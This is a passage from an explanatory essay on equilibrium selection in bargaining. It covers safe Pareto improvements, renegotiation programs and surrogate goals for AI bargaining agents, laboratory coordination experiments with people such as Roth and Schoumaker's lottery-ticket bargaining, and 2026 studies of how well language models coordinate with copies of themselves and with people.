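The gain also disappears in the mixed equilibrium, where each player expects 40 whether a clash costs 20 or nothing. Removing the cost raises the probability that each player demands 60 from 1/4 to 1/3. If both had kept demanding 60 with probability 1/4 after the lawsuit was gone, each would have expected 41.25.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for changes to the game that keep the players' incentives intact. The players first commit to what they will do after each possible pair of tokens, such as words on a slip of paper, and then each chooses a token. Each player's new payoffs must equal the old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A player's best reply to any belief about what the others will choose then stays the same, so the player has no reason to become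 more aggressive.

This requirement rules out many improvements. In the 40/60 game, the outcomes 60–40 and 40–60 use the whole pie, so neither player can gain without the other losing. Ann's payoffs of 40 and 60 must stay the same, and a rule of this form that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, including the −20. Letting Ann and Bob pay each other doesn't help, because payments can't increase the total.

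Payments do help in some less symmetric games. In a version of Chicken, the first driver gets 6 for daring while the other swerves, but the second driver gets only 5 for doing the same. With payments, the players can raise the first driver's crash payoff from −9 to −6 and slightly improve two of that driver's other outcomes, but the second driver gains nothing.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose selling the risk of waste to an outsider. Ann and Bob commit to using the whole pie whatever they demand. They create a security that pays its holder 100 minus the total they would otherwise have received, and they settle the rest between themselves so that each gets the payoff in the table. The security pays 140 after a clash, 20 if both demand 40, and nothing otherwise. In the mixed equilibrium, the probability of a clash is 1/16 and the probability that both demand 40 is 9/16, so the security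 is worth 8.75 + 11.25 = 20. If Ann and Bob sell it at that price and share the money, each expects 50 instead of 40. Each still loses 20 in a clash, so they have no new reason to demand more.

The scheme requires a buyer who is willing to estimate the odds and can't influence the bargaining. The price could also affect what Ann and Bob expect of each other, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest keeping it secret until after the game.

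### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked whether players who do have beliefs about each other would choose a safe Pareto improvement. Their players submit programs that read each other, as in Tennenholtz's model. Each player picks the best program given their own beliefs, which may be wrong. In one example, two people must agree on a time to meet:

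| | Bob: slot 1 | Bob: slot 2 | Bob: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann may submit a program that always insists on slot 1 because she thinks Bob's program will probably give way to it. If Bob makes the same mistake about her and submits a program that always insists on slot 2, they don't meet.

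A renegotiation program contains a default program, such as "always slot 1", and adds these steps:

1. If the other program does not renegotiate, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, follow the defaults.

If both programs propose slot 3 in place of a missed meeting, Ann and Bob get 1 each instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues also suggest replacing a war over territory with a lottery with the same odds, as in Powell's example. In Fearon's $100 dispute, the lottery would be worth $50 to each side, compared with $30 from war.

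Adding these steps carries no risk for Ann if Bob's program doesn't treat hers worse for being willing to renegotiate. In that case, she gets at least as much as her default would have got her if his program proposes the same improvement, and the same as her default if it doesn't. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if players are certain that their programs won't be treated worse for this reason, and choose to renegotiate when indifferent, each expects to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one.

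The no-punishment assumption is plausible, because Bob has no obvious reason to penalise a program that makes the same demands of him. But if he notices only that Ann's program renegotiates, he may demand more because he thinks she fears a clash. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists this possibility among the objections it wants to examine.

### Choosing among improvements

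Ann and Bob may also disagree about which improvement to use. Ann could propose replacing the lawsuit with a 60–40 split, while Bob proposes 40–60. If both insist, they end up in court. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and suggest that a player could accept whichever safe Pareto improvement the other demands, since even an unfavourable one leaves her no worse off than the original game would have.

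DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that doesn't require either player to be so compliant. Each player's program specifies a set of improvements it would accept, and if the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Both players must use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because each can get the same results under a different rule by changing their program's set.

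DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain beliefs, players have no reason to refuse a particular minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome, and the pair of minimums is called the Pareto meet minimum. In the scheduling game it is 1 each, since the efficient outcomes are 3–1 and 1–3. If Ann and Bob can demand any share of the pie and a clash gives each of them −20, it is 0 each, because one efficient outcome gives everything to Bob and another gives everything to Ann. When their demands clash, their programs can then give each of them 0 instead of −20, which is what each would have got by giving in completely.

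Ann would accept this minimum to avoid a worse outcome. If the programs would otherwise end at −20 each, adding 0–0 to her set gains her 20 whenever Bob's program also accepts it. Bob gets no more from 0–0 than he would by surrendering, so he has little reason to hold out for it. Ann should add it only against programs with which she would otherwise do worse. If she always included it, the rule might pick 0–0 when the programs could have agreed on something better for her.

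The proof therefore also requires Ann to be certain that Bob's program won't punish hers for adding such outcomes, and will either not respond or respond only by accepting some of them too. The Center on Long-Term Risk now thinks the published algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

Rabin guarantees the same minimum to players who talk first, but only if they know each other's strategies, apart from any randomisation, whereas DiGiovanni and colleagues allow the players' beliefs to be wrong. They also show that no higher minimum can be guaranteed. Even if the programs renegotiate many times and improve the outcome in every round, the players may finish barely above the minimum. This happens when each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, and so offers very little before then.

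The value of the guarantee depends on the game. In Fearon's dispute, the worst efficient division gives a side nothing, which is less than it expects from war, so the guarantee adds nothing. The lottery would give each side another $20, but both sides would have to agree to use it.

A larger choice of improvements can make agreement harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. When the players could make payments, safe Pareto improvements existed substantially more often and were worth substantially more. Choosing among them also tended to be a harder bargaining problem, because payments let the players dispute how to divide the gains.

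### Surrogate goals and norm-adaptive policies

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose someone can threaten an asset that is worth 100 to Ann, and she would lose 30 by giving in. Before any threat is made, she gives the AI system that bargains for her a new goal, which is to protect a worthless file as if it were the asset. The threatener can now threaten the file instead, and the system gives in as often as before. But if the threatener miscalculates and carries out the threat, Ann loses the worthless file instead of the asset.

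*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that a surrogate goal doesn't harm the threatener, unlike a commitment never to give in. Ann also doesn't need to work out who has the stronger bargaining position. But the threatener must believe that the system really cares about the file. If the threatener ignores the file and threatens the asset anyway, Ann may have changed her system's behaviour for nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version in which the system cares slightly more about the surrogate than about the original, which gives a threatener a reason to threaten the surrogate instead.

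Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive policies, which are meant to prevent the clash itself. A player with such a policy accepts several standards of fairness and follows the other player's standard if it is one of them. In the earlier bargaining problem, Ann could prefer Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule but go along with Nash's if Bob will accept nothing else. Cooperation was more common with these policies in Stastny and colleagues' experiments. But if Bob knows that Ann is flexible, he does better by insisting on the rule he prefers. Stastny and colleagues concluded that a player who can cooperate with more kinds of partner is also easier to exploit.

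### What the players must be able to verify

Even if a safe Pareto improvement doesn't itself change a player's demand, it can encourage the player to choose a higher one, knowing that a clash will do little harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. If Bob expects Ann to raise her demand for this reason, he may refuse to take part.

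The agenda describes two conditions that might reassure Bob. Under participation independence, Ann demands the same amount whether or not Bob takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, she demands what she would have demanded if she had known in advance that he wouldn't take part. Suppose Ann demands 60 whether or not Bob takes part, but would have demanded 50 if she hadn't expected him to. She meets the first condition but not the second. Bob loses nothing by taking part, since she demands 60 anyway. But if he refuses, her demand may cause a real clash that a demand for 50 would have avoided. Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary.

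Bob can't check either condition just by watching what Ann does, because he has to know what she would have done in a situation that never arose. The programs in DiGiovanni and colleagues' model can work this out because they read each other's code in full, but real agents may not be able to. Surrogate goals might require less information, since the threatener may only need to check that the system's goal has changed. The Center treats this as an open question.

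*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. In the desert example, each country can see whether the other raised an army, but would find it much harder to tell whether the other's negotiator really treated a clash between leaders as a war.

Some safe Pareto improvements need a binding instruction from only one player. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource and must also choose between two projects. The first robot has an incentive to steal the resource, so the second guards it, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner forbids it to steal, the second can stop guarding. But ending the guarding also changes how much the first robot gains from each project, and that might affect which project the robots choose. The owner therefore also tells her robot to value the projects as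 if the guarding had continued.

The order of commitments may matter too. An AI system that already cares about a surrogate goal when it sets its demands has a reason to keep them moderate, because it has something to lose. If it sets its demands first and leaves the surrogate goal to a successor, it can demand more without risking anything it cares about. Other players may then refuse to go along with the surrogate goal. The Center warns that AI systems or their developers could lose the option of using safe Pareto improvements by making crude commitments too early, which commitment races also encourage.

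## Do well-informed people reach the same equilibrium in experiments?

Safe Pareto improvements and graded rejection are worth implementing only if incompatible demands are common. Theorists have shown that fully informed players can make such demands, but not how often they do. To find out, economists have paid people to play games after telling them the rules and payoffs.

### Matching on a label

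People coordinate best in pure coordination games, where every equilibrium pays everyone the same, as in Schelling's game of heads or tails. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) ran experiments on such games in *The Nature of Salience*. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in their review *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, report that many later studies have confirmed that people find focal points easily when they don't care which equilibrium they reach.

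In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked 60 people to imagine that they and a stranger would get $100 each if both went to Chicago's Sears Tower or both went to the AT&T Building across the street. Ninety percent chose the Sears Tower. Two people drawn at random from such a group would match 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50 percent if they tossed coins.

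Even without a conflict of interest, people can miss a usable focal point. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, offered players sets such as Franklin Pierce, James Buchanan and Tianjin. Most chose Tianjin, the only option that isn't an American president. But when some of the options were famous, players did not reliably coordinate on the odd one out.

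### A difference of one dollar

Crawford and colleagues then made the skyscraper game slightly unequal, so that the building both players chose determined which of them got $101 and which got $100. Only 60 percent of 99 people now chose the Sears Tower, which lowers the chance of a match to about 52 percent.

These choices were hypothetical, but Crawford and colleagues also paid people to play a similar game with options called X and Y. As Isoni and colleagues report the results:

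| Payoffs if the players match | Players who chose X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

In all three unequal games, the players would have done better by tossing coins. With a difference of 10 cents, the players who stood to earn more from X chose it less often than the others did, so both sides tended to give way. This fits Hammond's explanation that players miss a meeting because each fears the other will insist. With larger differences, most players on both sides chose their own favourite, which fits his other explanation, that each hopes to get their favourite.

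Crawford and colleagues used a "level-k" model to explain the results. A player in this model guesses what a naive opponent would do and chooses the best reply, or goes a step further and chooses the best reply to that reply. The player's choice can change at each step, as in Ann's nested simulations of Bob.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether higher stakes improve coordination, as they should if carelessness is the problem. Payoffs ranged from one tenth to three times the original amounts. Higher stakes made people more likely to choose the obvious label when payoffs were equal, but had no effect on coordination when payoffs were unequal.

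A 2013 experiment by Isoni and co-authors was more like bargaining. Two players saw a board with two discs, each worth some money, and each player claimed a disc without seeing the other's claim. If both claimed the same disc, they got nothing. In one version, each player had one disc nearer to them, which suggested who should take which, while in the other the positions gave no such hint. The table shows the average share of the available money that players earned.

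| Values of the two discs | One disc nearer to each player | No hint from the positions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The hint was very useful when the discs were equally valuable and almost useless when one was worth ten times as much as the other. Isoni and colleagues attribute this more to the conflict of interest than to the inequality. In a later game, both equilibria gave the larger payoff to the same player, so the players had no reason to disagree about which to choose. They coordinated more often than in Battle of the Sexes, even when one player got 17 and the other 4.

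Another of these experiments casts some doubt on the idea that players coordinate more easily when they don't know whom a rule will favour. Players who knew only their own values for the discs, and so couldn't tell whether their interests conflicted, claimed the nearer disc less often than players who knew they had conflicting interests. However, the players couldn't talk, whereas Torges was thinking of developers who can negotiate an agreement.

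People also miscoordinate in the Nash demand game. In a 1992 experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe, two players earned £10 by pooling four aces, and then each demanded a share. When each had contributed two aces, 95 percent demanded £5. When one had contributed three and the other one, the cards suggested a split of £7.50 and £2.50, which competed with the equal split:

- Among players with three aces, 52 percent demanded £5, 24 percent demanded £6 and 12 percent demanded £7.50.
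- Among players with one ace, 48 percent demanded £5 and 33 percent demanded £2.50.

If we pair these players at random, at least 17 percent of pairs get nothing because one player demands £6 or £7.50 and the other demands £5. In another 17 percent, one player demands £5 and the other £2.50, which leaves a quarter of the money unclaimed.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

In all of these games, each player knows the sums of money but not how much the other player values them. Two people can disagree about whether a safe $8 is better than an even chance of $20. In 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf removed this uncertainty by having people bargain over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a prize, and the two players could have different prizes. If the players failed to agree by a deadline, both got nothing.

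Since each player either wins their prize or doesn't, attitudes to risk no longer matter. If winning is worth 1 to a player and losing is worth 0, then 40 tickets are worth 0.4, whatever the prize. As long as the players care only about their own winnings, they have complete information even if they don't know each other's prizes. A theory based only on payoffs, such as Nash's, therefore predicts that they will split the tickets equally and that learning the other's prize won't change the split.

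*Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) reports that players who knew only their own prize nearly always agreed to split the tickets 50–50. When players knew both prizes and the prizes were unequal, some pairs still split the tickets equally, while others gave more tickets to the player with the smaller prize so that both had the same expected winnings. With prizes of $20 and $5, for example, the $20 player would get 20 tickets and the $5 player 80, giving each expected winnings of $4.

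A follow-up experiment described the prizes in chips and hid what the other player's chips were worth. Players could have argued for equal expected winnings in chips, just as they had in money, but they went back to 50–50. Because chips don't matter outside the game as money does, the result suggests that people's ideas of a reasonable claim come from outside the game.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, examined whose knowledge made the difference. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and each always knew their own. The experimenters varied who knew both prizes, and whether this was common knowledge. Players could send each other messages as well as proposals. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* list how often they failed to agree:

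| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Agreements near 20–80 became common only when the $5 player knew both prizes. Disagreement was most frequent, at 33 percent, when the $5 player alone knew both prizes but didn't know that the other player did not know them. Roth explains that the $5 player then couldn't tell whether the other player was bluffing or honestly doubted that the smaller prize was only $5.

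Ann and Bob's case is closest to the one where both prizes were common knowledge. About one pair in six still got nothing, slightly more than when neither player knew the other's prize. The extra information gave the players a second reasonable division to argue about.

Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, explains why free negotiation can resemble the demand game. Players lose almost nothing by waiting until the deadline, so the outcome depends on the smallest share each will finally accept. In 1985, Roth suggested that players consider only the two equal divisions and choose between them as in a mixed equilibrium. In a simplified version, the $20 player demands 50 or 20 tickets and the $5 player demands 50 or 80. The $20 player is indifferent if the other has a 60 percent chance of demanding 80, because 50 × 0.4 = 20. The $5 player is indifferent if the other has a 37.5 percent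 chance of demanding 50, because 80 × 0.625 = 50. The chance that their demands clash is 0.6 × 0.375, or 22.5 percent, which lies between the 17 and 26 percent that Roth and Murnighan observed when both players knew both prizes. But Crawford notes that a larger experiment in 1988 showed that Roth's model does not fully explain how disagreement varies.

Roth also checked whether the $5 players who knew both prizes were asking for too much. When it was not common knowledge who knew what, these players reached fewer agreements but got better terms, and the two effects cancelled out. Neither type of player could have earned more by behaving like players of the same type who had different information. Their disagreements therefore look more like the result of a reasonable risk than of a mistake.

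### The same game with different histories

Learning the other player's prize could change what people expect or what they think is fair. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, separated these effects by manipulating expectations while keeping the game the same. Of these experiments, theirs therefore bears most directly on whether fully informed players can form incompatible expectations.

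Thirty students each played 25 games. Half the students could win $40 and half could win $10, and everyone knew both prizes. In each game, two players stated how many of the 100 lottery tickets they wanted. If their demands added up to more than 100, each then decided, without seeing the other's decision, whether to repeat their demand or accept the other's offer.

The students were in three groups of ten. In two of the groups, players spent the first 15 games facing a computer program that they believed was a person:

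- In the 20–80 group, the $40 players faced a program that demanded 75 to 80 tickets and never gave way. The $10 players faced one that accepted as few as 20.
- In the 50–50 group, the $40 players faced a program that accepted any offer of at least 50. The $10 players faced one that demanded 45 to 50 tickets and never gave way.

The third group had no programmed opponents and played among themselves throughout. For the last ten games, everyone played against people from their own group and could see how each opponent had done in games 11 to 15.

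| Group | $40 player's average share when they agreed | $10 player's average share when they agreed | Disagreements in 50 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–80 | 27.3 | 69.5 | 9 |
| No programs | 43.2 | 55.7 | 15 |
| 50–50 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 9 |

Roth and Schoumaker found no significant trend over the ten games, whereas the groups should have converged once the programs were gone if the payoffs and rules determined the outcome. In the 50–50 group, 32 of the 41 agreements were exactly equal. With disagreements counted as zero, the $40 players in that group averaged 40.8 tickets. The $40 players in the 20–80 group, who had the same prize, options and information, averaged 22.4.

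Harsanyi's theory derives rational players' expectations from the game itself, but this game was compatible with at least two sets of expectations, each self-reinforcing. A $40 player who expected opponents to insist on 80 tickets met opponents who had learned that insisting works, and so had little reason to expect anything else.

Roth and Schoumaker never paired players from different groups. On average, a $40 player from the 50–50 group and a $10 player from the 20–80 group were used to shares that add up to about 119 tickets. To agree, at least one of them would have had to accept less than usual, and we can't tell from the experiment who would have done so or how often. Even within a group, players' expectations weren't always compatible. One $10 player took part in five of the 20–80 group's nine disagreements. The group without programmed opponents disagreed most often, as we would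 expect if a shared history helps, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The design also depended on deception. According to the lecture slides, the results would probably have been different if the players had known they were facing a computer. They were fully informed about the payoffs, but not about where their opponents' reputations came from.

*Focal points and bargaining* (1993) reports a similar experiment with the demand game. The experimenters conditioned players to use one of four bargaining solutions, then observed how well the conditioning lasted. Isoni and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that an equilibrium can persist after experimenters induce it.

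### Giving one player the lead

Making one player stand out can be enough for a pair to coordinate. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Cooper and other researchers in which pairs played Battle of the Sexes, with each player earning 600 points for meeting at their own favourite and 200 for meeting at the other's. Pairs met at the first player's favourite in only 19 percent of games, but in 96 percent when that player could send a nonbinding message. One-way messages had also worked best in the 1989 experiment by Cooper, DeJong and colleagues.

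The 1993 experiment also tested forward induction. If Ann turns down a sure 300, Bob can infer that she expects 600. If she turns down only 100, he learns nothing, because either meeting would give her more. But when the first player could take 100 instead of playing, pairs who did play still met at that player's favourite 63 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent when the first player chose first and the other couldn't see the choice. These results support Hammond's argument that an unseen first move can help, and they suggest that much of what looks like forward induction is a tendency to follow whoever stands out.

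### Settling for the worst equilibrium

Groups can also end up in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known example in 1990. In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose a number from 1 to 7. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. Each person lost 10 cents for every step their number was above the group's lowest. The best reply is always to match the lowest number anyone else chooses, so any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. As in the Stag Hunt, everyone ranks the equilibria in the same order.

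Many people began by choosing high numbers, but within ten rounds the lowest number in every group was 1, and most people were choosing it. Pairs who played together repeatedly, however, usually reached 7. Someone who thinks that each other person is 95 percent likely to choose 7 should be confident with one partner, but with 14 others the chance that all of them choose 7 is only about 49 percent. Later experiments found the same downward drift, especially in larger groups and when the reward for coordinating was small compared with the cost of effort.

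Clifton and colleagues thought capable agents were unlikely to settle on a bad equilibrium together. But large groups of people who can't talk to each other often do. Other experimenters have helped groups escape bad equilibria by temporarily raising the reward for coordinating. Once people had seen each other choose high numbers, lowering the reward again made little difference.

### From people to perfect reasoners

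We can't infer how often perfect reasoners would fail from the failure rates in these experiments, because people make mistakes. Some results may come from limited reasoning, such as pairs doing worse than if they had tossed coins when the payoffs differed by 10 cents. Isoni and colleagues report that two people deciding together chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were nearly equal, so better reasoning might prevent some failures.

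People also care about more than money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Proposers usually offer much more than the minimum, and responders often reject offers below 20 percent. Responders may prefer nothing to an offer that feels insulting, and the proposer can't know exactly how small an offer a particular responder will accept. Some disagreements in the laboratory may therefore come from private information about preferences instead of miscoordination. Paying people in lottery tickets removes differences in attitudes to risk, but not differences in how much they resent a small share.

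People's successes also don't show that perfect reasoners would succeed. Players who matched on the Sears Tower relied on a shared background, like Schelling's two natives in New York, and backgrounds vary. In a 2014 experiment, Indian players were more likely to follow a label that pointed to an unequal outcome, while American players responded more to one that pointed to an equal outcome.

Mistakes are a less convincing explanation of Roth and Schoumaker's results. The $40 players correctly expected tough opponents in the 20–80 group and an equal split in the 50–50 group. If better reasoning would have led both groups to the same division, at least one group must have reasoned badly, but nothing in the payoffs or rules shows which.

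## Do more capable AI systems coordinate better?

Experiments with people can't easily separate how well two players reason from how much background they share. Researchers have more control with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they can pair a model with a copy of itself or with another company's model and make some models reason longer before answering. In experiments from 2026, stronger models coordinated better in some games, but longer reasoning did not reliably help.

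Two copies of a model with the same instructions have the same habits. Suppose one company's model chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, and another company's model chooses B 90 percent of the time. Two copies of either model choose the same option 82 percent of the time, but one copy of each does so only 18 percent of the time. A model can therefore coordinate well with its copies but badly with an independently developed model, even if both models reason equally well.

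### Playing against a copy

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 language models that the other player was running the same model. The copies played each game once and could not communicate. The researchers showed each copy the payoff table, instructed it to maximise its own reward, and asked how likely it was to choose each option. They then calculated the two copies' expected total payoff.

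Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were commercial systems that represented the most advanced models. The other 11 were small open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

The researchers scored the copies' play in seven types of two-player game, with two to ten options per player. A score of 1 means the copies reached the highest total payoff in the table, 0 means they did as well as a particular Nash equilibrium, and −1 means they reached the lowest total.

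Gemini scored 1.00 in five of the seven game types. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Battle of the Sexes and a public goods game. The open-weight models varied much more. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in Stag Hunt, but several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games, where both players gain by choosing different options. One model scored −0.88 in Battle of the Sexes.

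Size did not predict success among the open-weight models. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 did not consistently beat the 1-billion-parameter version. The two commercial models did much better in some games, but Sinishaw and colleagues ran them on different systems and for a different number of trials, so they can't attribute the whole gap to ability.

The researchers conclude that copies of a model can use the knowledge that they are copies, mainly in games where they have to match. Identical habits help two hunters who both need to choose stag, but they hurt two players who need to choose differently. However, the researchers report no comparison with models that did not know their partner was a copy, so the copies may have matched only because they had the same habits.

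### What counts as beating Nash?

The zero point of the scale is the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest total payoff, where "symmetric" means that both players use the same strategy. This standard is easy to beat in games with several equilibria, because a pair can "beat Nash" by playing a different Nash equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 9, 8 and 7, the worst symmetric equilibrium is for both players to hunt hare, for a total payoff of 14. Two other equilibria score higher. If both players hunt stag, they get a total of 18 and score 1. If each hunts stag with probability 7/8, which is the mixed equilibrium, their expected total is 15.75 and they score 0.44.

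In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to inform, so that outcome scores 0. Two copies that both keep quiet score 1, although either would gain by informing. The copies may keep quiet because of superrationality, or just from a habit of cooperating that they acquired in training. Either way, they have not selected an equilibrium. Nor have copies that both contribute in the public goods game, where a contribution helps both players but the contributor gets back less than they put in.

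Chicken can be misleading for a similar reason. With Clifton's payoffs from earlier, the highest total is 0, which occurs when both drivers swerve. Two copies that always swerve would score 1 without solving the problem of who gives way.

These choices make sense for measuring how much value a group of copies can produce. The most informative games for studying equilibrium selection are ones where the players must choose the same option or different ones, and where no option is best regardless of what the other player does.

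### Could the copies tell themselves apart?

Anti-coordination is hard for copies because they have to break the symmetry between them. Suppose two players choose between two options, and each gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If two copies in identical positions each independently choose the first option with probability p, their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at most one half, which is also their expected payoff in the symmetric equilibrium, so on average they can't do better than that equilibrium. The same is true with more than two options.

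Yet GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in games of this type. In the two-option example, a score of 0.86 would mean that the copies chose differently 93 percent of the time, so there was probably some difference between the copies or their inputs.

Player numbers would be enough for the two copies to coordinate, since Player 1 could take the first option and Player 2 the second. Sinishaw and colleagues call the copies Players 1 and 2 when describing their method, but write in their discussion that the copies had no "player index" to break the tie. They do not print the prompt each copy received, so it is unclear which description is right. The copies could also have broken the tie by whether their own payoffs came first or second in the table.

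When the copies had numbers, the commercial models used them as a focal point and the weaker models did not. That would be an advantage of greater capability, but it would depend on the experimenters supplying the numbers and on both copies sharing a convention for using them.

The models that scored below −0.5 overlooked a safe strategy, and better reasoning would have helped them. A player who chooses evenly at random will differ from the other player half the time, whatever the other player does. Each copy could therefore have secured an average score of 0 without predicting anything.

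The order of the options could also have helped copies match. The researchers rotated the labels so that a model that favours the first option wouldn't appear to coordinate. But if both copies saw the same rotated list, choosing the first option would still have made them match every time. That would be a legitimate way to coordinate, though it wouldn't work with a partner who saw the list in a different order.

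### Larger groups of copies

Sinishaw and colleagues also divided four to six copies of a model into two teams. They tested only the open-weight models in these games because the commercial ones would have cost too much. When each player had two options, every model scored above 0 in a game that rewarded both teams only if enough members of each team made the right choice. But eight of the 11 models scored below 0 in three other games, including one where the teams needed to choose similarly.

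With three options, most scores were below 0, and even the two best models scored clearly above 0 in only one type of game. The researchers suggest that more teammates and options make it harder for a copy to predict how the others will divide themselves.

Groups of copies can do much better if they see each other's choices. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton et al., 2026), groups of identical models played a repeated Stag Hunt in which each copy announced its choice in turn. In one version, a group of five succeeded if at least three hunted stag. The researchers secretly reversed some copies' choices, both in the announcements and in the game.

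Groups succeeded in about 97 percent of rounds when one copy's choices were reversed, but in only 12 percent when four copies' choices were. The copies' original choices would have led to success in 78 percent of those rounds, so the copies usually tried for the better equilibrium even when many of the announcements they saw were false. This somewhat supports Clifton and colleagues' view that capable agents are unlikely to settle on a bad equilibrium together. But the copies moved in turn and wanted the same outcome, so they had far less to resolve than Ann and Bob do when they divide a pie.

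### Florida or Ontario?

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether models find the same focal points as people. They gave more than 20 models the questions Bardsley and co-authors had used in experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question listed several options, and players who chose the same one won a prize. The models saw the options in different orders.

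Their measure of success is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives about 1. If a question has five options and everyone gives the same answer, the measure is 5.

When told to coordinate, people in Amsterdam averaged 1.85. Meta's Llama models averaged 2.24 and Alibaba's Qwen models 1.92, each combining answers from several versions. A mixed group, which pooled answers from seven models in three families, did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family matched more often because their answers varied less.

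Two groups can each coordinate well among themselves and still fail to coordinate with each other, as one Nottingham question shows. The options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were trying to match mostly chose Florida, which the researchers attribute to its fame as a holiday destination. The models tended to choose whichever option came first. When a new prompt told them to choose the option most unlike the others, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. With that prompt, the models scored 2.86 on the measure of success, close to people's 2.88, but a model that chose Ontario would not match a person who chose Florida.

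The researchers measured this problem by mixing people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When both were told to coordinate, the mixed group scored 0.54 lower than people alone on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham questions.

The models matched each other more often when a cultural prompt told each one that it and its partner were people from Nottingham and that it should choose accordingly. With this prompt, the seven models did as well as people or better. On a question about times of the week, for example, they now nearly always chose Saturday night, as most people did. The models already had enough information to find that answer, but the prompt had to specify which background to reason from. The experimenters solved part of the coordination problem for the models by giving them all the same instruction.

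### More reasoning, more candidates

Aharon and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning improves coordination, as it should if players miscoordinate because they reason too little. They ran GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning settings. Higher settings did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then chose by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option. The order of the options varied, so this rule did not produce a consistent answer.

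Another question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing a partner's answer mostly chose 2000. Models often chose 1979, the only prime number. When the prompt mentioned Nottingham and the reasoning setting was high, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

There is a good reason for each of these answers. A player who thinks longer can find more reasons, but still has to guess which one the other player will act on. Simulating Bob's simulation of Ann had a similar problem, since further levels of reasoning did not make the answer more likely to be right.

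The result comes from only two models by one developer, and a higher setting may produce more text without better reasoning. A stronger model might predict that its partner is unlikely to think of prime numbers or football, and it would then coordinate better because it had more information about its partner.

### Dividing discs with people

The questions about states and years involve no conflict of interest. Aharon and colleagues added one with the Bargaining Table, a game similar to the disc experiments by Isoni and co-authors. Two players sit at different places on a board with several discs, each worth points. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree about a disc, the player they chose gets its value. If they disagree, each player loses 20 percent of the disc's value. Every division on which both players agree is an equilibrium, so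 a board with five discs has 32 equilibria.

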